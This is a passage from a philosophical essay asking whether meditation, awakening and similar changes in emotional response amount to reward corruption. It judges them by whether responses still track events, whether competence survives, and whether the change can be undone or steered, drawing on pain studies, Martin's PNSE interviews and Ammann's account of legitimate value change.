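If she loses only her response to the insult, she still responds differently to the two events in nine of the ten pairs. The exception is the insult and the dull hour, which now get the same response. Her new responses would correlate with the old ones at 0.96, so a general questionnaire about her emotional range would probably miss the change. This pattern may be the closest to what the practitioner in *Enlightenment AMA* described, whose anger was almost gone but who still felt sadness.

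It is also the pattern where failing the test proves least. A Stoic would say that an insult merits no distress. A man who used to tense up at foreign accents, and no longer does, has lost a distinction without being harmed. Losing a distinction is a fault only if the distinction mattered, which depends on whether the old reaction was correct. So world-tracking can't be strictly necessary for a legitimate change, at least not for every pair of events. The adding example shows that it isn't sufficient either. It works best as evidence, and the evidence gets stronger the more kinds of event someone has stopped distinguishing.

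### Information-sensitive gradients

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, proposes something like the column in which everything goes up by 5. He would replace the ordinary scale of pain and pleasure with what he calls information-sensitive gradients of wellbeing, rather than uniform bliss. A person's worst moments would feel good and their best moments much better. A drop in wellbeing would then carry the information that pain carries now.

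Adding 10 to every value in the example would make all the experiences feel good without changing their order or the gaps between them. Bereavement becomes +1, the insult +6, the dull hour +10, the meal +13 and the child's success +18. Pearce's future people would be happy all the time, but their responses would track events as well as anyone's do today, so constant happiness alone does not make someone a wirehead.

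The arithmetic works only if feelings have no upper limit. If they stop at +10, the dull hour, the meal and the child's success are all +10, and the person can no longer feel the difference between them. Pearce hopes to raise the upper limit along with the lower one. Anyone who could raise only the lower limit would have to compress the whole scale into the range from +1 to +10, which would keep the order but shrink the gaps to about half their former size.

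A harder problem is whether a drop from +18 to +1 would motivate anyone to act. Pain is hard to ignore, but people often put off dealing with a moderate loss of pleasure. If the drop felt urgent and intolerable, it would motivate people as pain does, but then it would be hard to deny that it was a kind of suffering. Pearce can reply that cheerful people already choose better things over good ones without needing misery to motivate them. That is true when they choose a restaurant, but less obviously true when they need to take a hand off a hot stove.

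### A woman who smelled her burns

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman who has lived with a version of this problem, and who has since spoken publicly as Jo Cameron. At 66 she had a normally very painful operation on the base of her thumb. Afterwards she took nothing stronger than paracetamol, and her pain score was 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day. She had also broken a wrist painlessly, and she reported that Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a short-lasting "pleasant glow".

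She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues found that she had inherited two genetic variants which together seem to disable an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four controls. Her mother and daughter, who lack the rarer variant, appear to feel pain normally.

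Cameron's happy and active life is encouraging for Pearce, but it isn't a clear example of his gradients. She often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury. At those moments, a burning arm felt the same to her as an unharmed one, whereas a shift up Pearce's scale would have preserved the difference. Her case is closer to the silenced insult, except that a burn plainly matters. Her hip had also degenerated severely by the time surgeons replaced it, and she had reported no pain from it.

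She stayed safe because she had other ways of finding out that she was hurt, and she still cared whether she was. Once she smelled the burn, she knew what it meant. Her wounds also healed quickly, which made late discovery less harmful than it would be for most people. The case report doesn't record whether her moods rise and fall with good and bad news. Her anxiety score of zero shows that she was not anxious during the weeks it covers, but it doesn't measure whether she is sad at funerals. Since she was born this way, she is not a wirehead on any account. Her case is evidence about the harm of losing a signal, but one case can't show whether the cheerfulness and the burns have to come together.

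### What happens to pain in experienced meditators

Unlike Cameron, meditators claim to feel pain but mind it less. In an old Buddhist image, pain is one arrow and distress about the pain is another, and practice removes only the second. Researchers can test part of this claim because people can rate a pain's intensity separately from its unpleasantness. If practice preserves the information pain carries, rated intensity should stay the same while unpleasantness falls.

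Several experiments have found that meditation can make pain less unpleasant without making it less intense. In *Altered anterior insula activation during anticipation and experience of painful stimuli* (2012), Lutz, McFarlin and colleagues applied heat to novices and to experts who had each meditated for more than 10,000 hours. During a practice of open awareness, the experts rated the pain as equally intense but less unpleasant. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, a systematic review, reports that the study had 14 experts and 14 novices and a p-value of 0.001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show how much less unpleasant the heat was. Zorn and colleagues, in *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory‐affective uncoupling of pain* (2020), compared experts with novices who had two days of training. They also found that open monitoring,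 the practice of watching whatever arises without reacting, lowered unpleasantness but not intensity. *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (2010) reported the same result for open monitoring, but no effect when meditators concentrated on something other than the pain.

Gard, Hölzel and colleagues (2012), in *Pain attenuation through mindfulness is associated with decreased cognitive control*, gave unpleasant electric shocks to 17 mindfulness practitioners and 17 controls. In a mindful state, the practitioners reduced the unpleasantness by 22 percent and their anxiety beforehand by 29 percent, while the controls reduced neither. The practitioners' brains also responded more strongly in the posterior insula, a region that processes bodily sensation, and less strongly in areas involved in deliberate control, which counts against the idea that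 they were just distracting themselves. Lutz and colleagues also found stronger responses to pain in the experts' anterior insula, and Lutz told the Center for Healthy Minds, in *Meditation Expertise Changes Experience of Pain*, that this made the pain seem more vivid to them. The experts did not rate the pain as more intense, so vividness is his interpretation of the scans.

Other findings suggest that practice does affect the information pain provides. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain*, a 2023 review, includes a study in which Zen practitioners needed a stronger stimulus than other people to feel the same amount of pain. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* also links long practice to higher pain thresholds, even when people are not meditating. Someone who feels all pain less intensely may still be fully able to tell stronger stimuli from weaker ones, but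 someone who needs a stronger stimulus to feel any pain may get the warning late, as Cameron did.

In the most recent experiment, Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues (*Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing*, 2026) studied 19 monks and nuns who averaged about 19,000 hours of meditation practice and 15 people with under 250 hours. Everyone received brief electric shocks to the left hand while resting and during three kinds of meditation, and rated pain, aversion and identification with the experience from 1 to 100.

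In the less experienced group, loving-kindness meditation, which cultivates friendliness towards oneself and others, lowered ratings of pain as well as aversion and identification, compared with rest. The effect was largest for aversion (partial eta squared 0.45), followed by identification (0.38) and pain (0.31). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the type of meditation, after removing stable differences between people.

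The monks and nuns showed no significant change in any rating. They may have had little aversion left to remove, or the group may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. Kolev and colleagues also cite their team's 2025 analysis, which found that experienced meditators at rest dampen sensory signals early, before any emotional appraisal. If that holds up, years of practice may weaken the sensory signal as well as the distress. In the new experiment, however, switching from rest to meditation did not alter early sensory processing in either group. The conditions always came in the same order, starting with rest, so people may also have grown used to the shocks, although the researchers repeated the sequence three times to limit this.

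### What one level of heat cannot reveal

Even a clear result, with meditators reporting equal intensity but less unpleasantness, doesn't quite show that their responses change with the facts. Lutz and colleagues adjusted the heat until each person rated it 8 out of 10, and Kolev and colleagues set the shocks at a level each person found moderately painful. This is a sensible way to compare people with different thresholds, but it means that equal intensity ratings are partly a product of the set-up and that each participant's ratings come from one painful level.

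Testing whether a person's ratings still track the shocks requires ratings at more than one shock level. Suppose that before training she rated the unpleasantness of a severe shock at 8 and a mild one at 4. After training, she rates the severe shock at 6.24, which is the 22 percent reduction that Gard and colleagues found. That rating alone is consistent with three possibilities. If training lowers all her ratings by the same proportion, she will rate the mild shock at 3.12, and the gap will shrink from 4 to about 3.1. If it lowers them by a fixed amount, she will rate the mild shock at 2.24, and the gap will still be 4. If it has flattened her responses, she will rate the mild shock at 6.24 too, and her ratings will no longer track the shocks.

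A better experiment would give each person several temperatures in random order, before and after training, and measure how steeply their ratings of intensity and unpleasantness rise with temperature. If intensity rose as steeply as before and unpleasantness rose less steeply, the meditators' results would resemble the halved column in the table. Flattening seems unlikely, since people who felt equally bad about every sensation would presumably struggle with everyday activities, but it should still be measured.

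It is also hard to generalize from laboratory shocks to the rest of life. Participants know that the shock is harmless and will soon be over, so minding it less might even be the more accurate reaction. That reasoning doesn't apply to a death, which does lasting harm. The practitioners had also chosen to meditate, often for decades, and may have minded pain less to begin with. They knew what meditation was supposed to do for them, which could affect ratings of unpleasantness more easily than ratings of intensity.

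### When pain does not matter

Pain asymbolia shows that people can feel the intensity of a pain with little distress. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described it in the 1920s, and later neurologists linked it to damage to the insula. A patient with asymbolia can recognise a pinprick as painful and say so, but doesn't seem to mind. Some smile or laugh, and they make little effort to pull away. Many also don't flinch at threatening gestures, so the missing response isn't limited to pain.

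Patients with pain asymbolia and expert meditators both still feel the intensity of pain, but the patients don't find it unpleasant, while the meditators in the experiments found it less unpleasant than usual. The patients also don't flinch, which suggests that asymbolia involves more than the loss of an unpleasant feeling. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that they have lost the capacity to care about their own bodies, so pain no longer matters to them. If he is right, a simple way to tell the conditions apart would be to see whether a meditator ducks when a ball is thrown at his head. The pain experiments don't test this, because participants have agreed to sit still and take the shocks.

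Asymbolia also suggests that keeping the information is not enough. The patient knows about the injury, just as the reinforcement learner with the delusion box may know about the fire, but the knowledge does not lead to the kind of concern that injuries normally produce. Both would pass a tracking test that checked only knowledge or intensity ratings.

But people can act on information that doesn't hurt. High blood pressure is painless, and people take pills for it because of a monitor reading. Many also forget the pills, which is some reason to think that pain prompts action more reliably. Still, if a meditator with a rotten tooth notices the sensation, remains calm and goes to the dentist that afternoon, it is hard to say what suffering would have added. Nobody wants a toothache for its own sake, so with bodily pain it seems enough that the information reliably leads to the right action,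 provided that the person acts out of concern for the body and not merely to protect the calm.

That answer is less convincing for grief and love, as the meditating parent who felt nothing for their children suggests. Imagine a widower who chooses the right hymns, writes to all of his wife's friends and comforts the children, but feels no different from the week before she died. Most people think grief is partly a way of registering that his wife mattered, and on that view his response has stopped tracking her death, however well he has dealt with it.

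## Can the person still do what they could do before?

A test of competence compares what someone could do before a change in their evaluative responses with what they can do afterwards. Losing an ability counts against the change, but losing interest does not. The widower who chose the right hymns and felt nothing would do well on this test. The test is attractive because other people can see the result, so a sceptic and a contemplative who will never agree on what response a death merits can still agree that a man missed his train.

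A change can damage some abilities and spare others. A psychologist can measure general abilities, such as memory, planning and learning, in an afternoon. Social abilities, such as noticing that a friend is upset and knowing what to do about it, are harder to measure, and the friend is often the best judge. A change can also damage people's ability to know their own state accurately, such as whether they have slept badly or are clenching their jaw. This ability has the closest connection with reward corruption, because people rely on it when they say how their life is going.

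### Doing less without losing anything

Suppose a lawyer who used to work sixty hours a week takes up meditation and now works thirty. She may no longer be able to concentrate for longer, or she may have decided that a partnership isn't worth her weekends. Someone who only counts her hours can't tell which. Under this criterion, the change is evidence of corruption only if she has lost the ability to work the longer hours.

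Commenters on *Kenshō* ran into this problem. One said that whenever people made grand claims for meditation, he asked them to name somebody who had practised it, gone on to do something good and impressive, and given the practice some of the credit. He had asked about ten people, and none had named anyone. Someone else replied that if meditation makes people vastly happier, teaching it is one of the most useful things a successful meditator can do, but the first commenter probably wouldn't count a long career as a meditation teacher. The reply is fair, because people's achievements depend on what they were trying to achieve as well as what they were capable of.

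A better test gives the person a reason to try. Suppose a man kept nine appointments out of ten before he began meditating and now keeps five. A researcher offers him £50 for each appointment he keeps over the next month. If he goes back to keeping nine, he had just stopped caring about appointments. If he tries hard and still keeps only five, he has lost an ability.

The incentive has to be something the man still wants. If his desires have faded and money no longer interests him, the researcher could offer to give the £50 to a children's hospital instead. The researcher also has to decide whether to let him write reminders. With reminders, he could keep every appointment despite a badly damaged memory. That would show that the damage does him little practical harm, but not that his memory was intact.

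Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs found that meditation can lower motivation without lowering performance. In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (2018), they had some people do a short mindfulness exercise and others do something else, then gave them all tasks, most of them mundane. Those who had meditated were less motivated to do the tasks, apparently because they were thinking less about the future and felt less aroused, but they generally performed just as well. Hafenbrack and Vohs suggest that meditation also helped people put their worries aside and concentrate, which made up for the lower motivation. It would therefore have been a mistake to infer lost ability from lost motivation. However, the study tested only a brief exercise, so it is a poor guide to the effects of twenty years of practice.

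The line between ability and wish is not always clear. The neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who, after damage to structures deep in the brain, might sit all day doing nothing, although they could reason and act normally when someone prompted them. An incentive test supplies a prompt, so they might pass it. Yet they have surely lost more than a wish, since a healthy person can get started unprompted. A good test of planning should therefore sometimes leave people alone to see what they do.

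### A patient and her dial

Portenoy and colleagues reported a much clearer failure in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). Their patient, a 48-year-old woman with severe chronic pain, had an electrode in her thalamus, which relays sensation to the rest of the brain. She could adjust the current herself, and she soon found that it produced erotic sensations as well as relief.

At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to restrict her access, but after a short break she demanded the device back. Later she had anxiety attacks and periods of almost complete inactivity.

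Her pleas to her family show that she still wanted to stop and could not, despite a strong incentive, so her aims had not simply changed. The neglect alone would not prove that she had lost an ability. If she had calmly explained that she no longer thought washing or family life worthwhile, we could believe, though with difficulty, that her aims had changed. Testing for competence gives the right verdict here without requiring anyone to decide how much pleasure an electric current merits.

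But the case is easy partly because she was miserable. The people who worry the sceptics say that they have never been better.

### 319 interviews

Most arguments about whether awakening damages competence go back to Jeffery Martin's study of persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE). In *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (2020), he reported on 319 adults who said they had experienced PNSE continuously for at least a year. He found the first participants through books and public documents, then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Each participant had to belong to a community that accepted their claim. He travelled to meet them, mostly in their homes, and most interviews lasted 6 to 12 hours.

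On average, the participants were 54 and had been in PNSE for ten years. Of those who gave their sex, 78 percent were men. About 14 percent had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer. The change came to some during prayer or deep despair, and to others while they were reaching for the soap in the shower or playing with a cat.

All of them described a sense that life was fundamentally okay, even though their circumstances had generally not improved. Their accounts otherwise differed, and Martin sorted the participants into "locations" along a continuum. He chose that word because "stages" or "levels" would have implied that some were better than others. About 95 percent of participants were in the first four locations.

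| Location | Sense of self | Emotion | Sense of agency | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger, but still individual | Good and bad, with bad feelings passing quickly | Present | Personal memories come up less often |
| 2 | No central observer, often a feeling of oneness | Increasingly positive | Reduced: things seem to unfold without a "doer" | Some people start to forget appointments |
| 3 | Merging with God or a universal consciousness | One constant feeling of love, joy and compassion | Present | Personal memories matter less |
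| 4 | No individual self at all | Usually none | None | Severe trouble with appointments |

At the earlier locations, participants still reacted to events. Men who used to be furious when another driver cut them off might still swear and make a rude gesture, but said they recovered within 2 to 90 seconds. Nearly all participants who estimated how much their thoughts had declined said between 80 and 95 percent. They could still think through a problem, because most of the thoughts that had gone were about themselves. They generally believed their mental abilities had improved because these thoughts no longer got in the way.

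The few people who had moved past Location 4 reported some of the most alarming losses. Some remained unconscious for days or longer after a transition, or had serious trouble with basic bodily functions. Colleagues found three of them passed out on the living-room floor after they missed work. These people could not have gone to work, whatever the incentive. But the losses were usually brief and accompanied the transition, so they do not show what someone can do once the new condition has settled.

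### What the girlfriend noticed

A person's belief that their mind works better than ever is weak evidence if the change has also affected their ability to judge. Doctors who assess memory loss have a similar problem, because patients may not remember how much they forget, so the doctors often ask a relative as well. A description of someone's state by a partner, friend or colleague is called an informant report.

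Martin's first participant was a retired doctor in his sixties, at Location 2, whom Martin had known for more than twenty years. The man's father and sister died within a week, and he was having serious trouble with one of his children. Martin invited him to dinner and brought another researcher along. While the man told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful, the researcher took the man's girlfriend to the bar and asked her whether he had shown signs of stress.

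She had noticed many signs of stress. He was sleeping badly and eating differently, his muscles were much tenser than usual, his mood had changed, his sex drive had fallen and his health was suffering. When Martin asked him the same questions, the man reported no stress, although his medical training had taught him to recognise all these signs. Two other participants under severe strain showed the same pattern.

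The man may still have been right about his feelings. His girlfriend could see that he was tense, but not whether he felt at peace. The psychologist Simine Vazire found in 2010 that people judge their own anxiety better than their friends do, while friends are better judges of traits such as intelligence, where vanity biases people's views of themselves. But he was wrong about his sleep, appetite and muscles, and that is a failure of self-knowledge however peaceful he felt. It matters because a person who doesn't know that he is sleeping badly won't do anything about it.

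His body had evidently responded to the deaths, unlike the imagined widower's. If the tension and lost appetite were part of grief, some of his responses still reflected the facts even though his view of himself did not.

An earlier version of the paper described a more direct check, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes at length in Slate Star Codex's *The PNSE Paper* (2019). Participants often said they had become more aware of their bodies, so Martin arranged private yoga sessions and watched. The instructor would put her hand on a tense muscle and ask the participant to relax it, but the participant would insist it was already relaxed. This is better evidence than the dinner, because the instructor was touching the muscle at the time. But the passage doesn't give the number of participants or compare them with ordinary yoga students, who also misjudge their muscles. Martin left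 the sessions out of the 2020 version.

The same earlier version contains a weaker check. Some participants said they could no longer be racist or sexist, so Martin asked them to take Project Implicit's online tests, which measure how quickly people associate one category with another. All of them showed some bias on the tests. As readers of Slate Star Codex objected, psychologists disagree about whether these tests measure prejudice at all. The participants' claim was rash, but the tests can't show it was false.

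### Colleagues, agency and appointments

Just after the change, many participants worried about how they would explain themselves at work, but then got through a whole day without anyone remarking on it. They had kept their hobbies, politics and taste in clothes, and many never told their families. The main exception was people who had been depressed, whose improvement others noticed.

This is some evidence that the participants had not lost much, since colleagues tend to notice when someone can no longer do their job. But it is not an informant report, because the participants themselves said that nobody had noticed. Someone who can overlook his own insomnia might also miss signs that a colleague has noticed a change. If the colleagues really saw no difference, they also didn't see the participants become kinder or wiser.

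At Location 4, participants said that they could not take any action or make any decision, and that life simply unfolded while they watched. They had lost the *feeling* of deciding, but they could still make decisions. Those Martin met included a doctoral student, a young professor with a promising career and an executive who sat on several boards, all of whom were apparently doing well in demanding jobs.

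A person's actions may continue after they say that their inner self has gone. Listeners expect such a person to lie on the sofa all day, because most people think of their actions as the work of an inner self that exerts its will. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and the brain, compares their mistake to one Julius Caesar might make. Caesar thought that Jupiter made lightning. If a time traveller told him that Jupiter does no such thing, he might conclude that lightning would stop, but there would be as much as before.

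Participants' complaints about their memory were also partly mistaken. Near Location 4, they often said they could hardly recall their life history, but in conversation they recalled it as well as anyone else in the study. They also thought their short-term memory was poor. Martin saw a few people forget what someone had said moments earlier, but they mostly remembered recent events when he asked. Participants overrated their awareness of their bodies and underrated their memory, which suggests that they had general difficulty judging their own state, not just a tendency to view it favorably.

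Participants seemed to have real trouble with appointments. They might reliably collect a child from school every day and yet forget a visit to the doctor. Many wrote things down at once, and Martin found their lists stuck to televisions, computer monitors and doors, and near toilets. Participants consistently said that they would rather stay in PNSE than get this ability back. The lists indicate that they still cared about appointments, so the forgetting was probably not a change of aims. They could apparently still plan, too, because they had noticed the problem and found a way round it.

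### How far to trust the study

Martin never tested participants' memory against that of a comparison group. People in their fifties who don't report PNSE also forget appointments and leave lists by the door, so without a group of the same age and education, we can't tell how much of the forgetting is due to PNSE. He gave participants standard questionnaires on personality and wellbeing but did not publish the results, which he considered unexceptional.

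The study also can't show how common either damage or good functioning is, because of how its participants were recruited. They volunteered after other participants had recommended them, and each belonged to a group that endorsed the claim. People whom awakening had left unable to hold a conversation would be unlikely to sit through a twelve-hour interview. The sample would also miss people who had functioned well for years outside any community.

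The sorting into locations rests largely on Martin's judgement. He conducted the interviews himself and spent up to an hour at the start adopting each participant's vocabulary. He recognised the locations only partway through, so he could not say exactly how many people were in each. He also introduced participants to one another during the research, which may have made their accounts more alike. He shuffled the order of the options in his questions and shared interviews with other researchers, but these precautions don't remove the problem.

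His enthusiasm for PNSE, which made some readers of *Kenshō* suspicious, is a reason to take his reports of problems seriously, because he had little motive to invent forgotten appointments or an oblivious doctor. The reports of improved thinking deserve less credit, because the participants, the interviewer and the communities around them all had reasons to welcome good news.

### Two ways of explaining the gap

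Alexander believes the participants, though he admits the mismatches make it tempting to think they are making things up. Many people with no history of lying describe the condition, and nothing in their accounts seems wildly impossible to him. He concludes in Slate Star Codex that enlightenment changes people's inner experience without transforming their personality, their productivity or even their self-understanding. He suggests that extreme peace could be invisible from outside, as extreme misery can be, and compares Martin's participants with psychiatric patients who are constantly miserable yet hold down stressful jobs. These patients may tell him that everyone must be able to see them falling apart, when they are well dressed and speaking fluently.

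The comparison is a reply to the view that a real inner change would have to show in behaviour. But it also weakens competence as a test of corruption. If someone can be wretched for years without any outward sign, normal performance at work is very weak evidence about a person's evaluations, including whether they are merited.

Byrnes suggests that ordinary people can become more anxious by noticing their own anxiety. For example, a friend's email about her health makes someone anxious, and then the thought that *he* is anxious makes him more anxious. If he no longer thinks of a self that owns these feelings, noticing the anxiety doesn't add to it, and it fades unless he has some further reason to worry about the friend.

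Whether this is an improvement depends on how much anxiety he had to begin with. Byrnes thinks anxiety is useful because it makes people attend to problems they would rather ignore. Someone with too much anxiety stays in bed, while someone with too little may not worry about a lump he ought to show to a doctor. The retired doctor at dinner could be an example of someone with too little.

Having fewer thoughts about oneself could also explain the forgotten appointments. People usually remember a Thursday dentist appointment because the thought of it comes up unprompted earlier in the week. Someone whose mind rarely wanders to his own plans gets fewer of these reminders. He still remembers the school run because it is part of a routine. This explanation fits the evidence and can be tested. If it is right, people in PNSE should do badly at remembering to act at an unusual time, but do as well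 as anyone else when something in front of them provides the cue.

Byrnes has hardly meditated, relied heavily on Martin's paper, and has since said he thinks the second half of his account is partly wrong. One meditator objected that breaking a loop of anxious thoughts would not explain why the calm he has learned works better on physical pain than on anxiety, or why it even makes pleasant sensations better.

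### Calm reports and stressed bodies

The retired doctor's case raises the possibility that meditation changes what people say about stress more than it changes the stress. *Brief mindfulness meditation training alters psychological and neuroendocrine responses* (Creswell, Pacilio and colleagues, 2014) reports something similar from an experiment on 66 healthy students. For three days in a row, 31 of them did 25 minutes of guided mindfulness training, while the other 35 spent the same time learning to analyse poems.

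Each student then took a standard stress test. They gave a five-minute speech about why they would make a good administrative assistant, in front of two evaluators trained to be cold. They then counted backwards from 2083 in seventeens for five minutes, starting again after each mistake. They rated how stressed, anxious and insecure they felt, and gave saliva samples so that the researchers could measure cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress.

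The students trained in mindfulness reported less stress than the others, but their cortisol rose more. Blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. The cortisol response was largest in students who had been low in everyday mindfulness before the training.

A magazine report on meditation's harms, which one commenter on *Kenshō* quoted, took this to mean that the students expected meditation to calm them and gave answers that contradicted their bodies. That is less likely than it sounds, because the recruiting material and consent form did not mention meditation, and both groups thought they were in a study of attention training and performance. Creswell and colleagues think the training led novices to cope more actively, which took effort and raised cortisol while making the task seem less threatening. Cortisol also rises during hard exercise, so a high reading doesn't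 prove that someone is suffering without knowing it. The girlfriend's observations were cruder than a saliva test but a better guide to how the man was doing.

Creswell also worked on a larger trial that points the other way. In *Acceptance lowers stress reactivity* (2018), Lindsay, Young and colleagues randomly assigned 153 stressed adults to one of three smartphone courses, each with a 20-minute daily lesson for two weeks. One course taught people to monitor their experience and accept it, another taught monitoring alone, and the third taught ordinary coping skills such as problem-solving. In a similar ordeal afterwards, those who had learned acceptance had smaller rises in cortisol and systolic blood pressure than people on either of the other courses. All three groups reported moderate stress, with no obvious difference between them.

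In other trials too, self-reported stress and cortisol did not change together. *Brief mindfulness-based training and mindfulness trait attenuate psychological stress in university students* describes a randomised trial in which the control group painted. Anxiety and perceived stress fell significantly only in the mindfulness group. Cortisol fell slightly more in the painting group, but the groups did not reliably differ. In the ReSource project, which compared several kinds of mental training, mindfulness practice alone did not reliably lower cortisol under social stress. According to *Investigating differential effects of socio-emotional and mindfulness-based online interventions on mental health*, only the courses with daily ten-minute exercises in pairs reliably lowered it.

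So a gap between reported and bodily stress also occurs without awakening, and meditators do not always report less stress than their bodies show. The trials mostly involved beginners, whereas Martin's participants had been in PNSE for ten years on average. The monks and nuns in Kolev and colleagues' 2026 experiment were highly experienced, but the researchers measured their responses to electric shocks, not whether they kept their appointments or knew how well they had slept. A useful study would recruit people like Martin's participants, record their sleep with a wristband for a month, and then ask both them and their partners how well they had slept.

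### Losses that meditators do notice

Not everyone whose abilities decline is content about it. *The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl et al., 2017) reports interviews with 60 Western Buddhist meditators about difficult or unexpected experiences, and with 32 teachers and other experts. The researchers sorted what they heard into 59 categories, including impairment at work and changes in executive functioning, the ability to plan and to control one's attention. One of the researchers was Willoughby Britton, whose work includes the account of the parent who felt nothing for two small children.

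They list changes in motivation separately from changes in thinking, the distinction the lawyer's case requires. Some people's difficulties were mild and brief, while others had to go to hospital. In a separate account, a meditator told Britton that practising "letting go of concepts" had damaged their ability to form new memories and to remember what words and colours meant. This is plainly a loss of ability that no change of aims could explain.

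Lindahl and colleagues sought out people who had run into trouble, so we can't estimate from their interviews how often it happens. Harvard Gazette's *Altered states through yoga meditation more common than thought* (2024) describes a broader survey of 3,135 adults in the United States and Britain. About 45 percent reported altered states associated with practices such as yoga, meditation and breathing exercises. These included ecstatic thrills and feeling detached from one's surroundings, and for a substantial minority the experiences were negative. The 45 percent is not a rate of impairment, because someone can have an unpleasant experience without losing any ability.

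These meditators are in some ways less worrying than the contented doctor, because they know something has gone wrong and can look for help. If they are distressed because their abilities have declined, their evaluative responses are working as they should.

### The cult member and the new parent

An accountant might join a cult, come to believe that its leader can do no wrong, and be delighted to hand over his savings. He could still keep the cult's books perfectly, learn its scriptures by heart, organise its conferences and be kind to new members. He would do at least as well as before on any ordinary test of memory, planning or social skill. These tests would not detect his delight in being robbed, which is a good candidate for corruption.

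He may still be able to appreciate reasons, even though he ignores excellent evidence against the leader. He may do it well when he audits someone else's accounts, and if he were offered a large donation to the cult for the best possible case against its leader, he might write a very good one. If he can state the case and remains unmoved, an onlooker who calls him incompetent is saying that the case *should* move him. That is a judgement about whether his reactions fit the facts, so the onlooker is no longer relying on competence.

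A woman with a three-month-old baby might sleep four hours a night, forget appointments, lose track of conversations and have cut her work by half. Her evaluative responses have also changed drastically, because a whimper she would once have ignored on a bus now gets her out of bed at three in the morning. By the competence test she is worse off than many of Martin's participants, but hardly anyone would call her love for the baby corrupt.

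The incentive test accounts for part of this. If she works less because she prefers to be with the baby, her aims have changed but she has lost no ability. But no bonus would make her remember names after four hours' sleep, so that loss is real. Lack of sleep causes it, and if her sister took the baby for a few nights, her memory would recover and she would love the baby just as much. Her poor memory is a side effect of acting on the new response and doesn't show that the response is mistaken.

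The forgotten appointments in PNSE may not be separable from the calm in this way. If Byrnes is right, the same reduction in thoughts about oneself produces both the calm and the forgetting, so a participant could not get his memory back and keep all of his peace. Even then, he might be willing to accept the forgetting, as a novelist accepts being vague about the shopping while she is writing, and a missed appointment wouldn't contradict his claim to be at peace.

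The doctor's failure to notice his own insomnia is harder to dismiss as an acceptable loss. When he told Martin that all was well, his judgment left out his sleep, appetite and health. He did not know about these problems, although his girlfriend did. If he had known, his peace might still have been merited.

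## Can the change be undone, or steered while it happens?

If the retired doctor's girlfriend had told him how badly he was sleeping, he might have decided that he was better off before his awakening. The criterion of reversibility is whether he could then have gone back.

To undo the change, a person needs both a means of going back, such as a switch or a period of abstinence, and the capacity to choose it. A separate requirement is that the person can slow or stop the change while it is happening. Someone can have one of these without the others.

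The pain patient who could not leave her dial alone had the means to undo the change, since the dial could turn down the current at any moment, but she lacked the capacity to use it that way. This went on for about two years before her family pressured her to seek help, according to *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank.

As with competence, someone who merely doesn't want to return hasn't lost the capacity to do so. To have the capacity to decide under English law, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision (Meier and D'Sa, 2025, *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*). The woman with the dial might have met this standard, since she understood her situation well enough to beg her family to restrict her access. But she couldn't stick to her decision,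 so a test of reversibility has to include that ability too.

### Three ways to end up loving jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment and philosophy, centres her account of legitimate value change on the person's power to steer it. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions, and applies it to the process by which someone's values changed rather than to the resulting values. The result is hard to judge neutrally, because a change can look irrational by the person's old values and rational by the new ones. Onlookers can still examine how far the person determined the change, and whether that person could "course-correct" by slowing, halting or redirecting it.

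In her first example, Daniel is so bored by jazz that he dozes through part of a concert with a friend who loves it. He senses that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves jazz too. The philosopher Agnes Callard would say that he has a "proleptic" reason, one that rests on a value he cannot yet fully grasp. Nobody forces Daniel to carry on, and he could stop after any concert.

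Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make every member love it too. She may have chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology to take the process out of her control. Finley's case is less clear. A recommender system shows Finley video after video about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no inkling at the start that this would happen, and the company designed its system more to make money than to broaden anyone's tastes. Such systems can also encourage compulsive watching, though closing an app is much easier than leaving a cult. Ammann doesn't classify Finley's change as legitimate or illegitimate.

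Her sense of "legitimate" differs from the one that just means "not corruption". Suppose Daniel and Elsa end up loving the same records in the same way. If the music merits that love, Elsa's response is as accurate as Daniel's, even though the cult seriously wronged her. If the music is worthless, both are mistaken.

Even so, the process provides evidence about the result. The cult's methods would presumably have worked just as well with recordings of a vacuum cleaner, so Elsa can't learn anything about jazz from her love of it. Daniel would probably have given up if he had still heard only noise after several weeks, so his persistence is some evidence that he found something. Finley's enthusiasm is weaker evidence than Daniel's, because people often keep watching things they don't much enjoy.

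This evidence is only as reliable as the judgement of the person steering the change. Olds and Milner's rats were also free to stop pressing the lever that stimulated their brains, but they kept pressing it.

### The commenters' objections

One of Ammann's readers thought that the cult was a badly chosen example, because real cults lose nearly all their recruits. He also thought that people overstate how bad value shifts are. In his view, someone who joins a new social group first pretends to share its values, finds that others react badly to insincerity, and ends up actually holding them. He had no objection to this. If he is right, people acquire many ordinary values without much steering. Children have even less control over their upbringing, and Ammann says she wants to test her account against parenting and education. She says the account is only a starting point.

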